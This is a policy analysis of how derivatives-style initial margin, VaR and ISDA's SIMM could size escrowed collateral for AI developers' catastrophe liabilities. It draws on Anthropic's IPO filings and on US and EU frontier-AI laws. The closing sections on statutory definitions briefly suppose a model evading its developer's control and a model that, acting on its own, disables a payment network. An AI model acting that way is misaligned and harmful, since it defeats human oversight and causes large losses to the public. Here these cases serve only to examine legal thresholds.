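# Using derivatives-style initial margin to size collateral for AI catastrophe liabilities

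## Why hold collateral against an AI developer's future liabilities

Initial margin is collateral that one party to a financial contract hands over in advance so that the other can recover its losses if the first defaults. Banks and funds that trade derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the oil price) post it to each other under rules that governments wrote after the 2008 financial crisis. They size it to cover the estimated losses in nearly all cases, typically 99 out of 100. In principle, the same method could size a fund for people who might be harmed by a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The developer would pay into an escrow account that it could not draw on and that would pay claims after a catastrophe.

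One reason to hold collateral is that victims may recover little if the developer goes bankrupt. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer with $10 billion of assets causes $100 billion of damage. It can't pay and goes bankrupt, and its victims become unsecured creditors, who have a claim on the company but no right to any particular asset. Secured lenders are paid first. If they have lent $4 billion against everything the company owns, $6 billion remains for the victims to share with suppliers, bondholders and anyone else with an unsecured claim. If those other creditors are owed $20 billion, the $6 billion must cover $120 billion of claims, and each victim gets five cents on the dollar.

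### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court would award. In a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the legal economist Steven Shavell argued that such a company spends too little on preventing accidents. It can lose at most its own assets, so it has no financial reason to treat a loss that would ruin it differently from one ten times larger.

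Suppose the developer has a 1% chance each year of causing the $100 billion accident, and a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year (0.5% of $100 billion), well over its cost. But the developer has only $10 billion to lose, so the safeguard would save its owners only $50 million a year (0.5% of $10 billion), and they do better without it. Under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, the developer would need $40 billion of assets before the safeguard paid for itself.

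A negligence rule gives developers a somewhat stronger incentive to buy the safeguard. If courts treat the safeguard as the required standard of care, a developer that buys it owes nothing after an accident, so it avoids the whole 1% risk of liability instead of half of it. The break-even point falls to $20 billion. Shavell shows more generally that negligence motivates companies to take care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does, provided that courts can tell who took care. Courts may not be able to tell with AI developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues for strict liability in a model bill partly because developers keep their design, training and safety choices to themselves, so victims cannot prove negligence.

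Shavell also showed that such companies tend to underinsure because part of the premium for full cover would pay for losses they could otherwise leave their victims to bear.

Collateral increases victims' recovery only modestly if the developer's other assets survive the accident. If $5 billion of the $10 billion is moved into escrow, the victims get that $5 billion outright, but only $1 billion is left for unsecured claims. Their total recovery rises from $5 billion to about $5.8 billion, and suppliers and bondholders recover less. The gain is much larger if the accident destroys the developer's ordinary assets, which seems likely when customers leave and regulators shut models down. If those assets lose 60% of their value, the secured lenders take everything outside the escrow account, so the victims get $5 billion with the account and nothing without it. These figures don't show whether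 collateral also makes developers more careful.

### How derivatives traders came to post margin

Derivatives traders faced a version of this problem in September 2008. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, its trading partners had to seek repayment alongside its other creditors. The insurance group AIG had sold credit default swaps, contracts under which it promised to pay if certain debts went bad. Because AIG had a high credit rating, many buyers did not require collateral up front. Then mortgage securities lost value, rating agencies downgraded AIG, and buyers became entitled to collateral that AIG could not provide. On 16 September, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion.

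AIG is the closer parallel for an AI developer. For years, AIG earned income from an activity with a small chance of enormous losses, and it set aside too little to cover them.

In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that standardised derivatives should go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect margin from both. Some contracts were too unusual to clear, and in 2011 the G20 called for margin on those too. Two international bodies of regulators, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the International Organization of Securities Commissions, published a common standard in 2013, and national regulators phased it in from 2016.

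The standard covers two kinds of payment. Variation margin settles changes in a contract's market value. If a swap between two banks gains $3 million for one today, the other pays it $3 million, usually within a day or so. Initial margin covers losses that build up after a default. When a bank stops paying, its partner needs time to replace the contract, and prices may move against the partner in the meantime. The partner estimates its potential future exposure, a high but plausible figure for what the bank could come to owe it over that period. If the debt would grow by no more than $12 million over ten days in 99 cases out of 100, then $12 million is the initial margin, ten days is the horizon and 99% is the confidence level.

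The harm an AI developer might cause in the future has no daily market price. A developer therefore could not make daily payments to reflect changes in its expected liabilities, as a bank does when its derivatives change in value. Whether the collateral was sufficient would depend almost entirely on the advance estimate.

### VaR and CVaR

There are two common ways to turn a range of possible losses into one number. Suppose a company believes that its loss next year is equally likely to be any of these ten, in millions of dollars:

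0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 9, 30, 250

Value at risk (VaR) is the level that losses have a stated probability of staying at or below over a set period. The 90% VaR here is $30 million, because nine of the ten losses are $30 million or less. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average of the losses beyond the VaR level. The only loss above $30 million is $250 million, so the 90% CVaR is $250 million. At 80%, the VaR is $9 million and the CVaR is $140 million, the average of $30 million and $250 million.

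If the worst loss were ten times as large, at $2.5 billion, the 90% VaR would still be $30 million, but the 90% CVaR would rise to $2.5 billion.

Collateral equal to the 90% VaR pays every claim in nine cases out of ten. In the remaining case, it leaves victims $220 million short with the original list and $2.47 billion short with the altered one. A derivatives trader can often tolerate a shortfall, because price moves beyond the 99% level are usually not many times larger than the move at that level, and the trader has its own capital to cover the difference. The public has no such capital to absorb an AI catastrophe, and the rare, enormous loss is the main reason to want collateral.

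### Why capital and insurance are not the same thing

Capital is the amount by which a company's assets exceed its debts. A company with $10 billion of capital can lose that much before its creditors lose anything. But capital is an entry on a balance sheet. No victim has a right to any part of it, and managers can spend the assets behind it on chips at any time. Collateral, by contrast, consists of identified assets that the company has pledged for a stated purpose and that an independent custodian usually holds.

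Insurance is another company's promise to pay. It costs less than holding collateral because an insurer can back many policies with the same pool of money, as long as the losses don't all arrive together. A developer might pay a few tens of millions of dollars a year for a billion dollars of cover (these prices are also invented), while collateral would tie up the full billion. But the promise has limits and exclusions, and it depends on the insurer staying solvent through the disaster that triggers the claim.

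### Anthropic's disclosure and its accounts

In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering. It warned that, given the possible scale of a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity to cover the harm (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

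Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence about the size of any loss. It is better evidence about insurance, because reports from outside the company support it. According to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026), the largest AI companies were already struggling to buy as much cover as they wanted, and some had considered setting aside investors' money instead. Insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear that the costs could be extremely high. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to build a working market. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even a non-catastrophic loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s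 IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Anthropic could pay for a disaster without insurers up to a point. It could probably pay an award in the tens of billions of dollars, which would bankrupt most companies. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, counting cash, short-term investments and an available credit line. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that the share sale in November raised more than $81.3 billion. The total is about $228 billion, before subtracting what the company has spent since September and assuming that lenders would still honour the credit line after a disaster.

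Most of Anthropic's reported net loss for the first nine months of 2026 is an accounting adjustment. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion for the period, of which the adjustment makes up $94 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains how a similar charge arose in the first half of the year. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and as the shares became more valuable, it had to record the notes' rising value as a loss. No cash left the company as a result, and he puts cash flow for that half at plus $3.9 billion. The operating result, which excludes the notes, was a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third.

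The spending commitments are more worrying for a future victim. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. Money that could pay victims today may therefore be gone by the time of an accident. If the company then broke its contracts, suppliers could claim damages in the same queue as the victims. Holders of the uncapped indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses without limit) that Sellers found in the prospectus could also claim in that queue.

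Victims could not collect Anthropic's market value either, which Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, puts at $1.5 trillion. That figure is what investors think the company's future profits are worth, and a catastrophe would cut it sharply. Shareholders also do not owe a company's debts. The judgment-proof problem therefore probably begins at liabilities in the low hundreds of billions of dollars for Anthropic, and at much smaller liabilities for a developer with a weaker balance sheet.

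### What the law requires now

Three US states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, summarizes them as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In the European Union, the AI Act covers the same companies.

| Law | Timing | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
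| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
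| EU AI Act | Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The details of the state laws come from The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act* and the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Next Web's August 2026 article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* describes the Commission's powers.

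None of the four makes a developer hold insurance, a bond or collateral against the harm its models cause. Fines are no substitute, because they go to the government rather than to victims and are small compared with the losses at issue. New York's $1 million fine equals roughly eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a bill amending the RAISE Act, does, however, give a role to the Department of Financial Services, which knows the subject from supervising insurers and state-chartered banks.

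The federal government has turned to liability. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). President Trump said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October, his new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", or face unspecified consequences.

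Legal experts doubt that current law can keep AI developers careful. Few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent does damage or how careful a developer has to be, and both the developer and the user shape what a model does. Clearer rules would still leave the problem Shavell described, which is that the threat of lawsuits can't be relied on to keep developers careful unless they have enough money to lose. According to Eastland, no US official has yet proposed a way to ensure that they do.

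Congress is considering several AI bills and drafts. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House Democrat's draft would make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

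Illinois SB 3444, filed in February 2026, would shield AI developers from liability for mass-casualty events under certain conditions, and OpenAI supports it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. If such a shield applied, the developer would owe the victims nothing, and there would be no debt for collateral to secure. Any collateral rule therefore needs either a rule that makes developers liable or a fund that pays victims even when developers aren't liable.

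Compulsory financial cover for AI developers is so far only a proposal. In 2024, for example, law professor Gabriel Weil argued for mandatory liability insurance alongside stricter liability. As of early December 2026, no known law requires a developer to post collateral based on an estimate of the losses it might cause.

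## How initial margin is calculated for uncleared derivatives

Since September 2016, the largest derivatives dealers have had to estimate possible losses in advance. Their method comes from *Margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (2020), an update of the 2013 standard by the Basel Committee and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). The Committee's current rulebook, *Margin requirements*, contains the same calculation.

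The standard specifies the loss that the collateral must cover and allows two ways of calculating the amount of collateral. A firm can use a risk model that its regulator has approved or look up percentages in a fixed table called a margin schedule. A regulator setting collateral for AI developers would have the same choice.

### Which firms have to post it

The rules apply to financial firms and to other companies whose failure could threaten the financial system. Governments and central banks are exempt, and so are ordinary companies, such as an airline that hedges its fuel costs. National regulators decide exactly which firms are covered.

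Whether the initial margin rules apply also depends on size, which the standard measures by notional amount, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments. In a €100 million interest-rate swap, for example, one side pays a fixed rate on €100 million and the other pays a floating rate, but neither pays the other the €100 million itself. A corporate group comes under the rules if its uncleared derivatives average more than €8 billion of notional at the ends of March, April and May. From September to the following August, it must exchange initial margin with every other covered group above that threshold. The threshold was €3 trillion in 2016 and fell in stages until 2022. *EU eases non-cleared margin rules for smaller players* (Bartholomew, 2026) reports on EU proposals to cut compliance and reporting requirements for the firms that came under the rules in the last two stages.

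Firms above the line may leave up to €50 million of initial margin uncollected. If the calculated margin is €60 million, a firm must collect at least €10 million. The allowance applies once between two corporate groups, however many of their subsidiaries trade with each other. In the standard's example, a firm trades with three subsidiaries of one bank, each with a requirement of €100 million, and must collect at least €250 million in total. If each subsidiary had its own allowance, €150 million would be enough, and groups would have a reason to create more subsidiaries. An AI collateral rule with any allowance would need the same safeguard, because a developer could otherwise multiply the allowance by putting each of its models into a separate company.

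A party also does not need to collect margin from a counterparty that can never owe it anything. A bank that sells an option for full payment up front collects no margin from the buyer, who has nothing more to pay. The buyer does collect margin from the bank, which may have to pay out later.

### A 99% loss over ten days

The margin must cover an "extreme but plausible" rise in what the defaulting party owes. The standard defines this as a one-tailed 99% confidence level over ten days, where "one-tailed" means that only price moves against the surviving party count towards the 1%. Each party calculates its own possible loss and collects that amount from the other. The parties don't net the two amounts, so both have collateral locked away, usually with a custodian.

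The standard describes margin as "defaulter-pay" and capital, which absorbs any loss beyond the margin, as "survivor-pay".

A firm that uses a model estimates the 99% loss from past prices. It may use at most five years of data, which must include a period of significant financial stress, and it must weight every day equally. Without the stressed period, margin would fall in calm years and jump in a crisis, just when firms find it hardest to raise cash, a pattern regulators call procyclicality. Equal weighting helps to prevent this, because a model that favoured recent days would soon give the stressed days little weight. Under the standard, margin should also rise gradually rather than through sudden large calls.

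Five years is not much data for a 99% estimate. It contains about 1,250 trading days, or 125 separate ten-day periods, and only one or two of those lie beyond the 99% level. Overlapping periods (days 1 to 10, days 2 to 11 and so on) add little information, since one bad week shows up in many of them. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which crisis the data include. Derivatives traders have several crises to choose from, but a regulator of AI developers has no past catastrophes from which to pick a stressed period.

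### Why the horizon is ten days

The ten days allow time to close out and replace the trades. If a bank makes its last variation margin payment on Monday and fails on Tuesday, its counterparty bears every price change after Monday until the counterparty has confirmed the default, ended the contracts and bought replacements. Uncleared contracts are often unusual, so replacements can be hard to find and price.

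The ten-day horizon applies when the parties exchange variation margin daily. Parties that exchange it less often must add the days between exchanges, so exchanging it every five days requires a 15-day horizon. If each day's price change is independent of the last, typical price moves grow with the square root of time. The longer horizon then raises the margin by about 22%, because the square root of 1.5 is about 1.22.

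A flaw in an AI model could do harm for months before anyone noticed it, and the developer couldn't end its exposure by buying a replacement position. The ten-day horizon used for uncleared derivatives therefore doesn't suit AI, but the reasoning behind it still applies, because a regulator would have to ask how long losses could build up before someone stopped them.

### Offsets between trades

A bank that has made one bet on rising interest rates and a similar one on falling rates can lose less than the sum of the possible losses on each. Models may account for this only if the trades belong to the same asset class and fall under the same netting agreement, a contract that combines all gains and losses between two parties into a single debt if one of them defaults. The standard has four asset classes: currencies and interest rates together, equities, credit, and commodities.

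Gains in one asset class can never reduce the margin for another. If a credit derivative needs €10 million of margin on its own and a commodity derivative needs €6 million, the total is €16 million, even if the two have moved in opposite directions for years. Adding the amounts is equivalent to assuming that both losses happen at the same time. A simple model that treated the two as unrelated would give €11.7 million, the square root of 10² + 6².

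The Basel Committee and IOSCO justify this strictness by saying that relationships between asset classes such as equities and commodities are difficult to model and validate, and may break down in a crisis, when the margin is needed. Both reasons would apply more strongly to AI. Nobody has data on how losses from an AI-assisted cyberattack relate to losses from an AI-assisted biological attack, so a regulator following the same logic would calculate collateral for each and add the two amounts.

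### The margin schedule

The schedule sets margin as a percentage of notional. It is meant for smaller firms that don't want to run a model, for firms that prefer a simple and transparent rule, and for trades that no approved model covers.

| Type of derivative | Margin (% of notional) |
|---|---|
| Interest rate, up to 2 years | 1 |
| Interest rate, 2 to 5 years | 2 |
| Interest rate, over 5 years | 4 |
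| Credit, up to 2 years | 2 |
| Credit, 2 to 5 years | 5 |
| Credit, over 5 years | 10 |
| Foreign exchange | 6 |
| Equity | 15 |
| Commodity | 15 |
| Other | 15 |

The firm first applies these rates to each contract and adds up the results to get the gross margin. A seven-year €100 million interest-rate swap needs 4%, or €4 million. A €20 million equity swap, which pays out according to share prices, needs 15%, or €3 million. The gross margin for the two contracts is €7 million.

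The firm then reduces this figure to reflect offsets, using the net-to-gross ratio (NGR):

Net margin = 0.4 × gross margin + 0.6 × NGR × gross margin

The NGR compares what it would cost to replace all the trades together with what it would cost to replace only those that are currently worth something. Imagine that the interest-rate swap is worth €2 million to the party collecting the margin and that the equity swap is worth minus €1 million. If the other side defaulted, the collecting party would lose €1 million overall, which is the net replacement cost. The gross replacement cost counts only the swap with a positive value, so it is €2 million. The NGR is 0.5, and the net margin is:

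0.4 × €7 million + 0.6 × 0.5 × €7 million = €2.8 million + €2.1 million = €4.9 million

If these were the only trades between the two groups, neither would have to collect initial margin, because €4.9 million is well within the €50 million allowance.

The formula never brings the margin below 40% of the gross figure, however well the trades offset each other. That floor is useful because the NGR is only a rough guide to risk. It is based on what the trades are worth today, but the margin has to cover what they might lose over the next ten days. New swaps are worth almost nothing to either side, so small price moves can push the ratio of a new portfolio almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The ratio also covers every trade under the netting agreement, so it permits offsets across asset classes that the rules would not allow in a model. In the example, the loss on the equity swap reduces the margin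 on the interest-rate swap.

Firms may use a model for one asset class and the schedule for another, as long as they do so consistently. They may not switch between the two to get the lower figure.

### ISDA's model

Almost every firm that calculates initial margin with a model uses the Standard Initial Margin Model (SIMM), which belongs to the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the derivatives industry's trade body. A bank could build its own model, but it would need approval from regulators in each jurisdiction and would have to keep testing the model against actual results. Two banks with different models would also often disagree about how much margin to hand over, and a shared model avoids many of those disputes.

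The formulas in ISDA (2026) start from sensitivities, which measure how much a trade's value changes when one market price moves slightly. For interest rates, the move is one basis point (0.01 of a percentage point), and firms calculate a sensitivity in each currency for each of 12 maturities from two weeks to 30 years. For shares, the move is 1% of the price.

The firm then multiplies each sensitivity by a risk weight, a number that ISDA sets to represent a very large ten-day move:

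Weighted sensitivity = sensitivity × risk weight × concentration factor

The concentration factor is 1 for positions up to a threshold. Above that, it rises with the square root of the position's size, which makes sense because a market takes longer to absorb a very large trade. A position four times the threshold has a factor of 2, so it needs eight times as much margin as a position at the threshold.

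Next, the firm combines the weighted sensitivities. For two positions in the same currency, with no concentration charge, the formula is:

K = √(WS₁² + WS₂² + 2 × ρ × WS₁ × WS₂)

Here K is the combined margin, WS₁ and WS₂ are the two weighted sensitivities, and ρ (rho) is the correlation that ISDA assumes between the two rates. A correlation of 1 means the rates always move together, and 0 means their moves are unrelated. If one position hedges the other, its weighted sensitivity is negative, and the last term reduces the margin.

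Similar formulas combine the results for different currencies or industries, and then for different kinds of risk. Options require two further amounts, one for changes in expected volatility, which affects an option's value, and one for curvature, the tendency of that value to change faster as the market moves further.

The final step is simple addition across four product classes:

Total margin = rates and currencies + credit + equity + commodities

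A firm assigns each trade to one product class and counts all of the trade's risks in that class. For instance, it cannot use the interest-rate risk of an equity swap to offset that of an interest-rate swap.

#### An example with two positions

The risk weights and correlations in this example are invented. The seven-year swap from the schedule example changes in value by about €60,000 for each basis point, so a risk weight of 50 basis points gives a margin of €3 million. The €20 million equity swap changes by €200,000 for each 1% move in share prices, so a risk weight of 20% gives €4 million. The swaps belong to different product classes, so their margins are added, for a total of €7 million, leaving aside the equity swap's small interest-rate risk. The schedule gave €4.9 million, but with invented weights, the difference doesn't show which method usually produces a higher margin.

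Offsets appear if a second interest-rate swap replaces the equity swap. This one is a ten-year swap on €50 million in the opposite direction, and it changes in value by €40,000 per basis point. The weighted sensitivities are €3 million and minus €2 million. With a correlation of 0.9, the margin in millions of euros is:

√(9 + 4 − 10.8) = √2.2 ≈ 1.5

The schedule would require at least €2.4 million for the same pair, 40% of the €6 million gross margin. ISDA (2026) calls the schedule blunt and static in an article promoting SIMM to Australian pension funds. ISDA has an interest in saying so, but the example supports the criticism for well-hedged portfolios.

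The lower figure depends on the correlation between seven-year and ten-year rates, however. If that correlation fell to 0.5 in a crisis, the formula would give √7, or about €2.6 million, and the bank would be holding little more than half the margin it needed.

#### What a risk weight assumes

For options on shares, currencies and commodities, ISDA converts risk weights into annual volatility with this formula:

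Volatility = risk weight × √(365 ÷ 14) ÷ 2.33

Fourteen calendar days contain ten trading days. The 2.33 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which 99% of outcomes fall below the average plus 2.33 standard deviations. An annual volatility of 30% gives a risk weight of about 14%.

In a bell curve, the 99.9% move is only about a third larger than the 99% move. Real markets have heavier tails, meaning very large moves are more common, so ISDA corrects the volatility figure with a ratio taken from historical data. An AI developer's losses could have much heavier tails than markets do. A correction based on past losses would help little, because those losses include no catastrophe.

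### How often the numbers change

SIMM 2.8+2512, which uses data up to December 2025, has been in force since 11 July 2026. ISDA has since published version 2.9+2606, which uses data up to 30 June 2026. It will probably take effect in early December 2026, since the version from a year earlier took effect on 6 December 2025 (ISDA, 2025).

Until 2025, ISDA normally recalibrated the model once a year. It now does so twice a year, according to its announcement of the new cycle. The first recalibration covers every parameter and takes effect in July. The second covers the main risk weights for ordinary price moves and takes effect in December.

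The choice of data can greatly change how much collateral is required. *ISDA SIMM*, a note on version 2.6 by the margin software vendor Clarus, describes a data set that combines the 2008–09 financial crisis with the three most recent years. The crisis stays in from one version to the next, while the recent years are replaced as time passes. Version 2.7, which took effect in December 2024, no longer included the market turmoil of 2020. According to *Simm casts off Covid pain for $40 billion IM reprieve*, that change could free at least $40 billion of collateral, even though the banks' trades had not become any safer.

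### What regulators found in 2025

The Basel Committee and IOSCO's *Review of the implementation of margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (December 2025) found no material problems and proposed no changes. Its main evidence is data supplied voluntarily by 76 banks in 17 jurisdictions, as of the end of June 2024. The two bodies were assessing their own standard, and they measured how much collateral banks held without checking whether it had covered the losses when a trading partner defaulted. The review is therefore better evidence that banks can operate the system than that the 99% target is right.

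SIMM produced 90% of the margin the banks collected and 91% of what they posted. The schedule accounted for 8% and 7%, respectively, and other models for the rest. Outside the sample, more than 400 corporate groups use SIMM, and more than 40 jurisdictions permit it (Jakubowski, 2026, *ISDA SIMM reaches 10 years as non-cleared margin model expands globally*). Because so many firms rely on one model, risk weights that were too low would leave most of the market short of collateral at the same time. ISDA completed an outside validation of the model in April 2025.

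Initial margin has been smaller than regulators expected. In 2012, before the rules existed, banks held initial margin equal to about 0.03% of notional, and the Basel Committee and IOSCO predicted that this would rise to 0.5%. By 2024, it had reached 0.16% for margin collected and 0.12% for margin posted. On €1 billion of notional, that is €1.6 million collected instead of the predicted €5 million.

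The review offers several explanations but does not estimate how much each contributed. The 2012 forecast came before the final rules, firms may have moved more trades to clearing houses, and large firms may have chosen trading partners to keep their margin down. Notional amount is also a poor measure of risk, so the shortfall against the forecast doesn't prove that banks hold too little margin. Still, regulators overestimated the margin threefold even with data on real portfolios, which shows how uncertain such forecasts are. A regulator estimating the cost of a new collateral rule for AI developers would have less evidence to use.

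About 23% of the banks' uncleared notional fell outside the rules. The €8 billion threshold and the €50 million allowance accounted for about half of that, and most of the rest was exempt types of contract and trades older than the rules. Some banks voluntarily exchanged initial margin on exempt trades, but they collected only about 0.07% of notional. This suggests that firms would hold less collateral without the rules, although the exempt trades may simply be less risky.

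The review cites ISDA's own survey of 32 firms, which had collected $431.2 billion of initial margin on uncleared derivatives at the end of 2024, 3.3 times as much as in 2017. Regulation required 82% of it, and the parties had agreed on the rest themselves. The total was almost the same as the $430.9 billion of a year earlier, despite the $40 billion that version 2.7 might have released in December. New trades or changes in existing ones may have offset any such release.

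### Margin during the March 2020 crisis

The Basel Committee and IOSCO report that during the Covid crisis, the cumulative value of margin on uncleared derivatives rose from $1.6 trillion in February 2020 to $5.7 trillion in March. Variation margin rose fastest, from $0.9 trillion to $3.7 trillion, because it follows market prices daily.

Initial margin rose less on uncleared derivatives than on cleared ones, mainly because SIMM's risk weights stay fixed until the next version, so a portfolio's margin doesn't jump just because markets become more volatile. That spared firms some large demands for cash during the turmoil, but the margin didn't reflect the increased risk, and a default that month could have caused larger losses than the weights allowed for.

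Regulators have since asked for a model that reacts somewhat faster, and ISDA responded in part by adding a second calibration each year. The data are still five or six months old when a new version takes effect. A market shock can therefore take five months to a year to affect the risk weights, unless ISDA issues an extra version, as it did in July 2023.

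## Choosing the covered losses, the time horizon and the confidence level

Before two banks calculate margin on a swap, they have settled most of the difficult questions in their contract, including who owes whom, what the contract covers and how to end it if one of them defaults. A regulator setting collateral for an AI developer has no such contract and must answer those questions itself.

| Margin term | Meaning in derivatives | Decision for an AI regulator |
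|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | The other firm in the contract | Who acts for victims nobody can identify yet |
| Exposure | What the defaulting firm could come to owe | Which harms count |
| Variation margin | Daily payment for changes in market value | How often to reassess the risk |
| Close-out period | Ten days to replace the trades | How long harm could continue |
| Confidence level | 99% | How rare an incident the collateral must cover |
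| Netting | Offsets within one asset class | Whether to add up different kinds of catastrophe |
| Consolidated group | One allowance per corporate group | Whether a parent company must contribute |

### Who the collateral protects and who posts it

Nobody knows in advance who the victims of an AI catastrophe will be, so they can't calculate and collect margin themselves, as a bank does to protect itself against a default. A public body would have to act for them by setting the amount, appointing a custodian and deciding after an incident who gets paid. Only the developer would post collateral, since the public owes the developer nothing.

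Some of the victims will probably live abroad. *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, an October 2026 article from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how an infectious release could start in one country and harm people in several others, leaving it unclear whose courts would decide the case. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the worst cross-border harms would be more than any single state could remedy.

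A national regulator might therefore size the account for its own residents only, but the rules on who may claim have to match the losses in the estimate. Suppose an incident does $50 billion of damage, $15 billion of it to residents. A $15 billion account would pay residents in full if only they could claim, but it would pay only 30 cents on the dollar if foreign victims could claim too.

The regulator must also choose which developers post collateral. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose their heaviest duties on frontier developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is a poor test for collateral because a start-up that has trained a dangerous model but sold little is especially unlikely to be able to pay its victims. The original RAISE Act instead covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on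 computing to train frontier models, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two states' rules, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Spending is only a rough guide to danger, but a spending test would cover such a start-up.

### Which losses count

A regulator could count all the harm an incident causes, only the harm for which the developer is legally liable, or only harm above a threshold set in law.

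Counting all harm is the most complete measure of what the public could lose, but it includes losses that the developer may never owe. The account would therefore need its own legal power to pay for those losses.

Counting only the losses for which a developer is legally liable is the closest match to initial margin, which secures a debt. But the regulator then has to predict what courts will decide as well as how much damage a model might do. In biology, as NTI points out, one company may supply the AI model, another the biological material and a third the laboratory. If an accident costs $20 billion and a court holds the AI developer responsible for a quarter of it, the developer owes $5 billion, but it could owe the full $20 billion if the court can make any one defendant pay the whole sum when the others are insolvent.

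Misuse by outsiders is harder still to predict. Nuclear operators are liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to provide adequate security, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies should also be liable for misuse of their systems. The original RAISE Act was narrower, attributing harm by another person to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

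#### The statutory lines

The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2025) originally defined "critical harm". An amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced that definition with the same definition of catastrophic risk as *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025).

| | SB 53 and amended RAISE | Original RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more |
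| Financial damage | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | At least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property" |
| Number of incidents | A single incident | No such limit |
| Developer's role | Materially contributes to the harm | Causes or materially enables the harm |
| Weapons | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Creation or use of such a weapon |
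| Model acting without meaningful human involvement | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft | Any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| Loss of control | Model evades its developer or user | Not a separate category |

California's threshold also changed during drafting. The California Assembly's analysis of an earlier version puts it at 100 people and uses the broader phrase "rights in money or property". Negotiation probably shaped the final figures more than data on losses did.

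Legislators wrote these definitions to decide which risks developers must assess and report, and the definitions leave out some losses when used to measure compensation. Suppose a model acting on its own disables a payment network, destroying $400 million of data and equipment, costing shops $3 billion in lost sales and reducing the value of shares by $10 billion. Both current laws exclude falls in the value of shares. If courts decide that lost sales are not a loss of property either, the attack falls below the $1 billion threshold, although its victims lost $3.4 billion even without counting the fall in share value. The older wording would have covered lost sales more easily.

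A ruinous cyberattack that a human hacker closely supervises would also fall outside the definition, unless the model evaded someone's control. Many unintentional errors by a model running a power grid would fall outside it too, because they would not amount to one of the listed crimes. Neither law defines "incident", so if a model steals $500 from each of ten million people, it is unclear whether that is one $5 billion incident or ten million $500 incidents.

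The casualty and property thresholds also differ in dollar terms. At an illustrative value of $10 million per death, 51 deaths come to $510 million, about half the $1 billion property threshold. The original RAISE Act's threshold of 100 deaths would have come to $1 billion.

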